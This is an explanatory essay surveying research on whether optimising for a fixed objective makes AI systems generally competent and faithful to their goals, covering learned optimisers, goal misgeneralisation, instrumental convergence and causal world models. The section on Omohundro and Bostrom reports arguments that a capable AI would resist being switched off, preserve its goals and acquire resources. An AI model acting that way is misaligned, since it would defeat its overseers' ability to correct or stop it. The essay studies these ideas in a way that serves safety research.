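# Does pursuing a fixed objective make a system generally competent?

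## What is being asked about goal-directed systems?

A goal-directed system adjusts its actions when conditions change so that it still brings about a particular outcome. Examples include a woodpecker hunting for grubs and the arrangement of kidneys and muscles that holds the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%. The kidneys remove more water after a long drink, and the muscles release more after heavy sweating. Biologists, philosophers and engineers spent much of the twentieth century arguing over what such systems have in common, and AI researchers have since taken up the argument. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for their interest: an artificial system that competently pursues a goal may do harm once it leaves the conditions its designers had in mind. This worry assumes that the system is good at getting things done and that it keeps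 its goal in new surroundings. It is an open question whether hard optimisation for a single objective produces both properties, or either.

Goal-directedness is harder to define than the examples suggest. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two marks of it that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1977. One is plasticity, meaning that the system can reach its outcome by different routes and from different starting points. The other is persistence, meaning that internal adjustments keep the system on course when something disturbs it. But a marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it rolls back to the bottom from wherever one pushes it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers several extra conditions that might exclude the marble but still include the kidneys, and finds a counterexample to each. For instance, requiring two independent restoring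 forces would still count a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath as goal-directed.

Kenton and colleagues use a stricter test, which a system passes if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would keep its shape if the pipe were wider, so it fails. The test excludes marbles, but it also excludes the thermostat, which would not adapt if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. Most trained software agents also fail, because their policies are frozen once training ends. Kenton and colleagues accept this result. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and a thermostat considered together with its designers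 passes.

### The terms

The stock example in this literature, a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An *objective* is the quantity or outcome used to score a system's behaviour, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. It is fixed if it stays the same while the system learns or acts. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does, such as "go towards the smell". *Optimisation* is a search for policies, plans or actions that score higher on an objective, as when a breeder keeps only the offspring of the mice that found the cheese fastest.

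*Competence* is how well a system achieves an outcome in a stated set of situations. A mouse that gets the cheese in a maze in eight of ten trials is fairly competent in that maze. *General competence* is competence across many kinds of task and environment, including ones nobody optimised the system for. A mouse that can also dodge a cat and work a latch has some general competence.

*Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions for which a system was optimised and those it meets. A mouse trained in a thousand mazes with the cheese on the right meets such a shift when the cheese is on the left. *Goal fidelity* is the degree to which a system keeps pursuing the same objective when circumstances change. The mouse has it if it now turns left to reach the cheese. *Coherence* is the degree to which one consistent set of goals can explain a system's behaviour. A mouse that keeps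 running halfway to the cheese and back has little coherence. A system can be coherent without goal fidelity. If the mouse always goes to the empty right-hand corner, the goal of reaching that corner explains its behaviour, but it is no longer pursuing the cheese.

Systems vary in how faithfully they keep to a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure agents, reproduces a scale of this by Chiappetta and Mahari. A level-0 system only reacts, a level-1 system can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and a level-2 system keeps its goal within one context or over a short horizon.

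### Optimised systems and optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition. Someone searched through possible designs to find one that keeps water in a bottle well, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A network that labels images is usually similar, because training selected its weights for giving few errors, but the finished network runs no search. A program that compares possible routes and picks the shortest does run one.

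Training can also produce a network that has itself learned to search, and its search need not have the same objective as the training process. The training objective is the score used to shape the system, while the finished system's goal is whatever its own search (or some looser equivalent) now selects for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door. Giving 1 for reaching something red would have produced the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which of the two objectives the agent has learned. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go skilfully to a blue door or just as skilfully to a red object. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation and have since looked for it in trained agents.

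Biology has a close parallel in freshwater plankton, which move up and down each day in response to light. Okasha suggests that natural selection probably favoured this habit for a benefit correlated with light levels, such as avoiding predators. An artificial lamp would break that correlation, and the plankton would still respond to the light.

Any claim about a system's fidelity therefore has to specify the objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser, under distributional shift, to stay closer to its internal objective than to the training objective, because it computes its actions directly from the internal one. Such a system would look faithful to its internal objective but not to the training objective. They add that their argument assumes that internal search leads to coherent objectives, and that this needs more work.

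### Noughts and crosses with the winning rule reversed

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two players of noughts and crosses. One is a minimax program. Given the position and the rules, it follows every line of play to its end and scores each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, giving each position the highest value among the possible next positions if it is the program's turn and the lowest if it is the opponent's, and plays the move that leads to the best value. The other player is a lookup table that stores a move for every position. If someone filled the table with minimax's move for each of the few thousand positions, the two would play identically and neither would ever lose.

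Suppose the rule changes so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program needs only one change, which is to swap +1 and −1 in the values of finished games. It then recomputes everything else and plays the new game perfectly too. The table still holds the old moves, so when there are two crosses in the top row and the third square is free, it completes the row and loses.

No one could have distinguished the two players by their play before the change. For Shah, the purpose of saying that an agent pursues a goal is to predict how it will behave in circumstances nobody has yet observed. The minimax player seems to be trying to win and the table does not, although both played the original game perfectly.

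The minimax player's success depends on reading the rules afresh at each move. If nobody supplied the new rule, it would go on maximising the old values and lose exactly as the table does. To stay faithful to its objective when the rule changes, the program needs that objective stored separately from the moves, information about the change, and enough computation to solve the game again. It is also useless outside games of this type.

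Whether a system has kept its objective also depends on how the objective is worded. If the objective is to win, minimax kept it and the table did not, but the reverse is true if the objective is to get three in a row. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this point more generally in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all three descriptions, but in a changed maze it can fit one and not another. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A less drastic response is to fix the wording of the objective before the change and judge the system by that wording. The verdict is then relative to a description, but it can be checked.

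Shah argues that search, as in the example, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be goal-directed. A program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, which is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and many people pursue goals without having a goal written into their brains to consult.

### Three claims

The question in the title contains three separate claims:

1. The competence claim: optimising a system for one fixed objective makes it generally competent.
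2. The fidelity claim: a strongly optimised system goes on pursuing its objective when circumstances change.
3. The linkage claim: general competence and goal fidelity rise together, so that systems with more of one tend to have more of the other.

The lookup table is a counterexample to the competence and fidelity claims if they are meant without exception. No further optimisation could improve its play, yet it is neither generally able nor faithful. A defender can fairly answer that noughts and crosses is tiny. Nobody could store a move for every position in chess, so a system that plays chess well must compute something, and what it computes may be useful more widely. This reply makes the claims depend on the size and variety of the environment and the limits on the system. The linkage claim differs because it concerns a pattern across systems. It could be true even if the other two were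 false, for instance if better planning raised both competence and fidelity whatever the system had been optimised for.

Each combination of the two properties has at least a rough example.

| System | Objective | General competence | Goal fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large firm | Profit | High | High: it changes prices, products and suppliers when the market changes |
| Human beings | Spreading their genes, evolution's "objective" | High | Low: many people choose to have no children |
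| A thermostat | A set room temperature | Low | High: it compensates for cold nights and open windows |
| The lookup table | Winning at noughts and crosses | Low | Low: it goes on playing the old game |

Each of these placements can be disputed. The thermostat is faithful to its objective, but only over a range of disturbances that excludes the rewired heater. Firms contain people with aims other than profit. The comparison with evolution comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who offer it as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. People are also much more faithful to their own goals than to evolution's. Still, the table shows that the definitions allow a system to have either property without the other, so if the two do occur together, it is because of how systems are built or trained.

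### Is competence part of being goal-directed?

Writers disagree on this, and the disagreement matters, because a definition with competence built in makes the linkage claim partly true by decree.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing meets this definition however badly it plays. Definitions based on internal structure also require little competence, since an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues may search badly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. This requires a little more competence, because the system must succeed enough for its goal to be recognisable, but a weak chess player with a poorer grasp of the board can still be playing to win.

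*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea but arrives at something closer to a measure of competence. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices with a model in which it optimises a given objective, at some level of skill, than by assuming it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse must go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best such model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, a coin toss gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that makes mistakes is therefore rated less goal-directed, whatever the reason for them. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing an objective and avoiding it.

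Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that task performance tells us more about ability than about goal-directedness. They define the latter as the propensity to use the resources and capabilities one has towards a given goal:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full use}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the return, the total reward that a policy collects, π is the system's actual policy, and "full use" means the best policy available to a system with the same abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an imprecise measuring tool, and random choice gives 15 cm on average. A model that builds a 16 cm tower scores 0.5 if its measuring skill would allow 17 cm, but 1 if 16 cm is the most its skill allows. When Everitt and colleagues tested language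 models from 2024 and early 2025, most scored below 1. Many could estimate a block's height well when that was the only task but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The method requires an estimate of the system's abilities, which Everitt and colleagues get by testing each subtask separately, but few real tasks divide so neatly into subtasks.

This second approach tests the linkage claim better because it allows ability and the use of ability to vary independently. It does not by itself measure fidelity, because it scores a system on a given task without testing what happens when the circumstances change. The predictive measure has the same gap. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour in the conditions observed, where a spurious goal may predict behaviour as well as the true one.

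One way to test a system's fidelity to a goal separately from its skill is to change the situation while keeping its difficulty constant. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which had to walk to a goal square on a grid. Its moves were worse on larger and more cluttered grids, which could mean that it followed the goal less faithfully or that the problem was harder. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference. They also placed a key on some grids where no door needed one. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Since the agent had the skill to reach the goal, these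 moves look more like distraction than inability.

Some changes cannot test fidelity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a maze with no cheese, and another in which a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. In both, a mouse determined to find cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. A fair test has to keep the objective reachable and let the system's choices affect whether it succeeds.

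## Why would pursuing one objective produce general competence?

Very different goals call for many of the same means. A chess player, a hospital and a burglar all do better with accurate information, more money and a good plan. Omohundro (2007) applies this idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

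Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates the drives with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot is capable enough, it can change its own software. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would improve every later game, so it has strong reason to look for one. A careless change could do equally lasting damage, so it also has reason to study its own workings first. It can't play chess while switched off, which gives it reason to resist being switched off. More space, time, energy and matter would all help it play more or better chess. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being chess, and Omohundro expects the same pattern whether the machine runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He also expects such a system to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because rivals could exploit them.

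*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes a system's final goals from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help to achieve the final ones. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence and discusses five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

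An agent has reason to keep its goal from changing, because it will do less for its current goal if it later has a different one. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and rarely matters, or deter attackers by committing to retaliate even if doing so would harm its current goal. The wording of the goal also matters. If the chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in its win counter, it can do that without playing chess.

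For competence, the argument has five steps:

1. The system chooses actions by how much it expects them to further its objective.
2. Accurate beliefs, good planning and resources further almost any objective.
3. A capable enough system works this out.
4. It then acquires them wherever the gain exceeds the cost.
5. The result is a system that could do well at many other things.

Step 1 doesn't cover the table of stored moves for noughts and crosses, because the table doesn't choose moves by their expected results. Step 3 assumes some of the competence that the claim is meant to explain. Bostrom restricts his thesis to agents with enough intelligence, which he defines roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The argument therefore gives a reason why a fairly competent optimiser would become more competent, but it doesn't explain how optimising for one objective would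 produce a competent optimiser.

Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because most knowledge is useless for most objectives. Decision theory measures the value of a piece of information *I* by how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns *I* before it acts:

$$V(I) = E_I\big[\max_a E[U \mid a, I]\big] - \max_a E[U \mid a]$$

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for finding cheese that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If it must guess, its expected score is 0.5. If it can smell which side the cheese is on, its expected score is 1, so the smell is worth 0.5. Knowing the colour of the ceiling is worth nothing, because it would never change the mouse's choice. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value under idealised assumptions. Real learning, however, takes time, effort and memory, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom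 also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Step 5 has a gap as well. Omohundro describes a system that improves how fast it learns "within its domain", but a chess robot could become much better at rook endings without getting better at anything else. The step is more convincing for means such as money or computing power, which have many uses.

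The argument is strongest when the objective is open-ended and the agent has wide scope to act. Bostrom thinks an agent with fairly unbounded goals would value better reasoning very highly if it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Even a modest goal might not limit an agent's use for resources. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could always use more resources to recheck the count, provided it had nothing better to do with them.

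### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

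The orthogonality thesis relies on Bostrom's thin notion of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physically possible machines.

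This is a claim about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. By itself, it doesn't support the competence claim, because one of the combinations it allows is a sand-counter with very little intelligence. But it does mean that nobody can infer what a system is pursuing from its general competence.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) base their argument on the environment in which a system has to succeed. They work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

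A squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other animals that might steal them. Reducing its hunger therefore takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where things are. It would do better if it could also follow a conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less mess.

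Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward doesn't matter much. A squirrel that maximised its survival time would need much the same abilities as one that minimised its hunger. Even an agent rewarded +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, use tools, invent new technology and found a company.

The hypothesis is about agents that are already good at maximising reward. If an environment rewards only animals that can find buried nuts, then an animal with a high reward can find buried nuts, which is close to a truism. Silver and colleagues also make a bolder conjecture, that powerful learning agents will in practice become good at maximising reward in complex environments. They don't guarantee how quickly this would happen, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

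There is good reason to expect that pursuing one objective would produce an ability to learn, and not just a collection of specialized skills. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have hunted or farmed, gone blind or deaf, or faced locusts or war. No brain can store ready-made responses to all those possible lives, so it has to learn from experience.

### Objections to a single reward

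In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that agents maximise reward but deny that a single number, or scalar, is an adequate reward. They favour a vector, which keeps a separate score for each objective.

Part of Vamplew and colleagues' case is mathematical. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. Its designer combines the scores by giving speed a weight *w* and safety a weight 1 − *w*. The balanced policy then gets 4 whatever *w* is, while the better of the other two always gets at least 5, so no weights will make the robot choose the balanced policy, although many customers would prefer it. The designer could avoid this by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. That reward is still a single number, so the example shows a problem with weighted sums but not with single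 numbers in general. But Vamplew and colleagues also mention orderings that no single number can represent. If speed and safety can both vary continuously, one such ordering always puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties.

Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that an agent with a scalar reward will generalise to new tasks. They argue that if the reward changes greatly, the agent has no basis for adapting, because it has only observed the old one. An agent that keeps a separate score for each objective can learn about objectives that don't currently matter and switch to them almost at once when they do. Silver and colleagues could answer that a rich environment already contains such changes, so an agent must prepare for them to maximise its one reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might in theory develop separate internal scores this way, but think it more practical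 for designers to build them in.

They agree that a scalar reward is sufficient for learning, for imitation and for the basic use of language. They also grant that unrestricted pursuit of a single reward may lead to complex, intelligent behaviour, but object that it would be dangerous. Although their title suggests that they reject the competence claim, they mostly accept it.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, perception, language or generalisation. He traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' model of people as self-interested maximisers, but its origins don't show that it is false. Roitblat makes a more damaging objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He argues that designers build unstated assumptions into their models, and that without them the systems would have no intelligence for reward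 to bring out.

### A definition that contains generality

One objective would guarantee general competence, because general competence is what it measures. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

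Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in one environment with a complexity of 10 bits, and nothing anywhere else. Its universal intelligence is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earns only 0.1 in an environment of 3 bits gets 0.0125 from that environment alone, more than twelve times as much. Legg and Hutter accordingly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that just records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

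In a narrow sense, every agent in this scheme has the same fixed goal of maximising reward. But different environments reward different things, and the formula adds up the results over all of them. An agent that maximises the whole sum is therefore generally competent by definition, but an agent can maximise *V* in a single environment with only the abilities that environment requires. The formula defines general competence but doesn't show that pursuing an ordinary objective leads to it. The agent that would score highest, which Hutter calls AIXI, is purely theoretical, since no computer can calculate *K*.

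Critics also dispute the weights. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this justification for the formula. The weights greatly affect the ranking. If someone put most of the weight on chess, Deep Blue would be near the top.

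### Buying skill

By contrast, Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a system optimised for one measure often takes shortcuts on everything the measure leaves out. In machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, the winning models are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it. An image classifier may exploit surface textures instead of learning what the objects look like. If a trick gets the same score as a general ability and is easier to find, nothing pushes an optimiser towards the ability.

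A system can rely on tricks more easily when its designers supply what it would otherwise have to work out, either by building in knowledge of the task or by providing vast amounts of training data. Chollet argues that with no limit on either, experimenters can give a system as much skill as they like, and that skill is then poor evidence of how well the system generalises. In the 1960s, a researcher called Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, it is the developers who solve the puzzles in such cases, since they work out the abstract solution and write it as code.

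Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other tasks. A program can play equally well without those general abilities, which people find counterintuitive because they can't do the same. Chollet concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A proper test should use tasks new to both the system and its developers, because otherwise the developers may have done the generalising. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, grew into the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such definitions may be too narrow, since their benchmarks could measure aptitude for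 one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

Efficiency also differs from competence. A system that needed an enormous amount of training to learn a thousand kinds of task would still be competent at all of them. Chollet would worry about how it handles a new kind of task.

### AlphaZero, evolution and next-word prediction

Silver and colleagues' leading example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing them. Earlier researchers had tackled the openings, shapes, tactics and endgames of Go separately. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings, weighed local battles against the whole board and played safe when it was ahead. When its developers applied the same algorithm to chess, it acquired different abilities, including a grasp of king safety and piece mobility.

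A single reward produced many abilities that nobody had specified, but all of them are abilities to play one particular game. A network that has learned Go can't play chess until somebody trains it on chess. Only the learning method is general, which fits Chollet's distinction between the intelligence that researchers show in creating a chess program and the resulting program.

Within its game, AlphaZero seems to pursue the objective it was trained on. It looks ahead for lines of play that it rates as likely to win. It also tends to play safe when ahead, as we would expect from a system that pursues wins. A narrow win earns the same +1 as a large one, so such a system would have no reason to risk its lead for a bigger margin.

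Natural selection optimises for reproductive fitness, and it has produced generally competent humans. It has also produced bacteria and the sea squirt, so optimising hard for fitness was not enough to produce general competence. Organisms became versatile where the benefits to their fitness outweighed the drawbacks, and some lost abilities they no longer needed.

Animals don't pursue fitness itself, either. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have many innate rewards, including food, water, company and sex, and that reproduction is not one of them but a result of satisfying these other drives. Even the appetite for salt depends on several signals, including those from taste receptors and from detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. Pain demands an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry.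 Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single objective could replace all these drives. This goes a little too far, because one could write a single formula in which the value of food depends on hunger, though it still wouldn't be a formula for fitness.

Silver and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that evolution may have given animals an internal reward that differs from fitness but serves it, and that animals learn by trial and error to maximise this reward. On that account, the hypothesis still holds even though animals don't pursue fitness itself.

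Next-word prediction is the most striking example of one training objective producing broad abilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, throughout a huge body of text. By 2021, Silver and colleagues had credited this objective with progress on grammar, summarisation, dialogue and other problems that researchers had often studied separately. They doubted that it would be enough for intelligence, because prediction offers no principle for choosing actions. Developers have since used such models to build agents that write software and carry out long tasks. But they usually add training with rewards, so the agents' success doesn't show what prediction alone would have achieved.

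The most likely reason for the breadth of language models' abilities is the variety of the text they learn to predict. It includes recipes, proofs, contracts and chess commentaries, and no single method will predict them all. AlphaZero's objective is just as uniform, but meeting it requires a much narrower range of skills.

Chollet's objection applies here. A model trained on so much text may do well at many tasks because the text already covered them. Silver and colleagues raise a similar doubt about learning from any fixed set of data. They remark that records of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The model is broadly competent either way, but we can't tell from that breadth alone how much of its competence would carry over to tasks unlike any in the text.

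A trained language model doesn't seem to pursue accurate prediction as a goal. While it was being trained to predict text, its guesses had no effect on that text, so it never practised making its surroundings more predictable. When it answers a question, there is no correct next word to compare with its own. A system trying to keep its prediction error low might steer every conversation towards counting or endless repetition, which language models don't generally do.

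AlphaZero is the narrowest of the three and the only one that clearly pursues the objective that shaped it. Three cases can't establish a trend, especially since AlphaZero's designers gave it an explicit search for winning moves and nothing comparable directs a child towards reproductive fitness.

### How varied are the demands?

Whether one objective leads to general competence depends mainly on how varied the demands on the system are. On an open coast, a system rewarded for collecting round pebbles may need to understand tides and persuade people to help. In a sealed room with a button that releases one round pebble per press, the best policy for the same reward is to keep pressing the button, and further optimisation can't improve on it.

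The abilities a system needs depend on what it can observe and do, as well as on its objective. Omohundro would reply that a clever enough collector would try to leave the room, because there are more pebbles outside. He would be right if the collector could learn about the outside and act on it, but then the room would not be its whole environment. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so it had no use for money or a theory of human behaviour.

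Variety favours general abilities because memory is limited. If a situation consists of 20 independent yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible situations, and a computer can easily store a response to each. With 60 features there are more than a billion billion, which is too many to store. The system then needs rules that cover many situations at once, and such rules may also work in situations it wasn't trained on. But such rules exist only if the situations have something in common. Legg and Hutter leave incomputable environments out of their formula partly because most environments would otherwise have little structure for an agent to learn.

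Silver and Chollet are closer than they appear. Chollet allows that success at a task shows intelligence if the task requires learning new skills across a broad range. Silver and colleagues think life in the natural world is such a task, even with a single reward. They still disagree about shortcuts. The more a system can rely on stored data and built-in knowledge, the less it needs to learn general skills. Whether it will learn them anyway is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied by training agents on many varied tasks, and partly a mathematical one about what an agent must know to do well.

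The claim that pursuing one objective produces general competence is most plausible when the objective's demands are too varied to meet with stored answers but have enough in common for general rules to work, and when the learning method is good enough to find those rules.

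## What must an agent know in order to do well?

Several theorems let us infer what an agent must know from how well it performs. If they held for any agent that did well at one objective, they would go a long way towards proving the competence claim, because knowing how an environment works helps with almost any goal in it.

An influential early attempt to answer this question is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator responds to a system's changing state to keep some outcome steady. The theorem measures steadiness by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome never varies and rises as the outcome becomes less predictable.

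The theorem is weaker than its title. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it strictly establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning that it always gives the same response to the same state. That function may be constant. Suppose the temperature of a well-insulated cellar depends only on its heater, while the weather outside keeps changing. A heater stuck on one setting holds the cellar at one temperature, so the entropy is zero and no regulator can do better. Yet the heater responds to frost and heatwave alike and contains no information about either. For this reason Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. Minimal entropy doesn't even require the right temperature,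 since a cellar that is always at 40 °C is as steady as one that is always at 12 °C. (For linear control systems, engineers have a more rigorous version of the idea, the internal model principle.)

### A memorised route

A mouse whose only goal is to reach the cheese can do perfectly in an unchanging maze by memorising "left, right, right, left". Its regret, or how far its result falls short of the best possible, is then zero, so further training for this goal gives it no reason to learn anything else.

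An observer can learn very little about the maze from the mouse's route. If the observer knows that the mouse takes the shortest route, they can infer that these four turns lead to the cheese and that no other route is shorter. But the mouse would take the same route in countless mazes that differ in what lies down the other corridors. If the floor were slippery and the mouse sometimes slid into the wrong corridor, a fixed list of turns would fail, but the mouse could still manage with one stored turn for each junction. The same turns would often be best whether it slipped one time in ten or one time in five, so an observer couldn't tell from them how often it slips.

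An agent needs to know more only if its task varies. Either the environment or the objective can change while the other stays the same, and researchers have proved theorems for both cases using similar reasoning. If two possible environments call for different actions, no single policy is best in both, so an observer who knows that an agent does well can rule one of them out. After enough varied tests, only environments close to the true one remain.

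### One objective in a changing environment

Richens and Everitt study an agent with one fixed utility, a number that scores each outcome. The agent's environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as a patient's treatment, illness and symptoms. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables directly affect which, and with what probabilities. It can be used to predict what will happen if someone intervenes, as well as which variables tend to go together.

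Distributional shifts here are interventions on variables. Someone might fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it or reverse it, either always or with a certain probability. The agent is told what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must assess their risk without trial and error. Adapting to an unannounced change would be harder still, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

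Their main result is that if an agent has the best policy under every such shift, its policies determine the causal model. The proof relies on the points at which the best policy switches. Suppose a doctor must say whether each patient is still ill or has recovered, without examining anyone, and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In ward A, every patient has taken a drug that leaves 20% of them ill. In ward B, every patient is ill. A third ward takes each patient from A with probability *q* and otherwise from B, so the chance that a patient there is ill is

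$$0.2q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.8q$$

The best policy is to call everyone ill when the probability of illness is above one half, and recovered when it is below. The policy switches at *q* = 0.625. An observer who didn't know what the drug does could vary *q*, find where the policy switches and work out the 20% from that.

The observer can then repeat the test with untreated patients. If 90% of them remain ill, and the observer mixes them with patients who have all recovered, the switch comes at about *q* = 0.56. The observer knows both percentages, and the difference between them shows that the drug affects the illness. The full proof repeats this for one variable at a time, holding the rest fixed, starting with those that affect the utility directly and moving back to their causes. The observer must know the utility function and which variables exist, but doesn't need to look inside the agent.

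Real agents are rarely optimal. An agent with small, bounded regret may switch decisions slightly early or late, so the observer recovers only an approximate model. For small regret, the worst-case error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The observer may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and were able to learn the causal model from the agent's choices.

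The model covers only variables that affect the utility. The doctor needs to know about the drug, the illness and any symptoms that inform the decision, but not about the colour of the ceiling. The model includes causes that the agent never observes, because a change in one of them can change which decision is best.

There are exceptions even among the relevant variables. A variable might change the spread of the results without changing their average, in which case the best policy never responds to it. Such cases require an exact coincidence in the numbers, and the theorem excludes them by applying to "almost all" tasks. It also excludes tasks in which one policy is best whatever happens. If the doctor lost nothing by calling healthy patients ill, the best policy would be to call everyone ill, which requires no knowledge of the drug.

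### Using the model for something else

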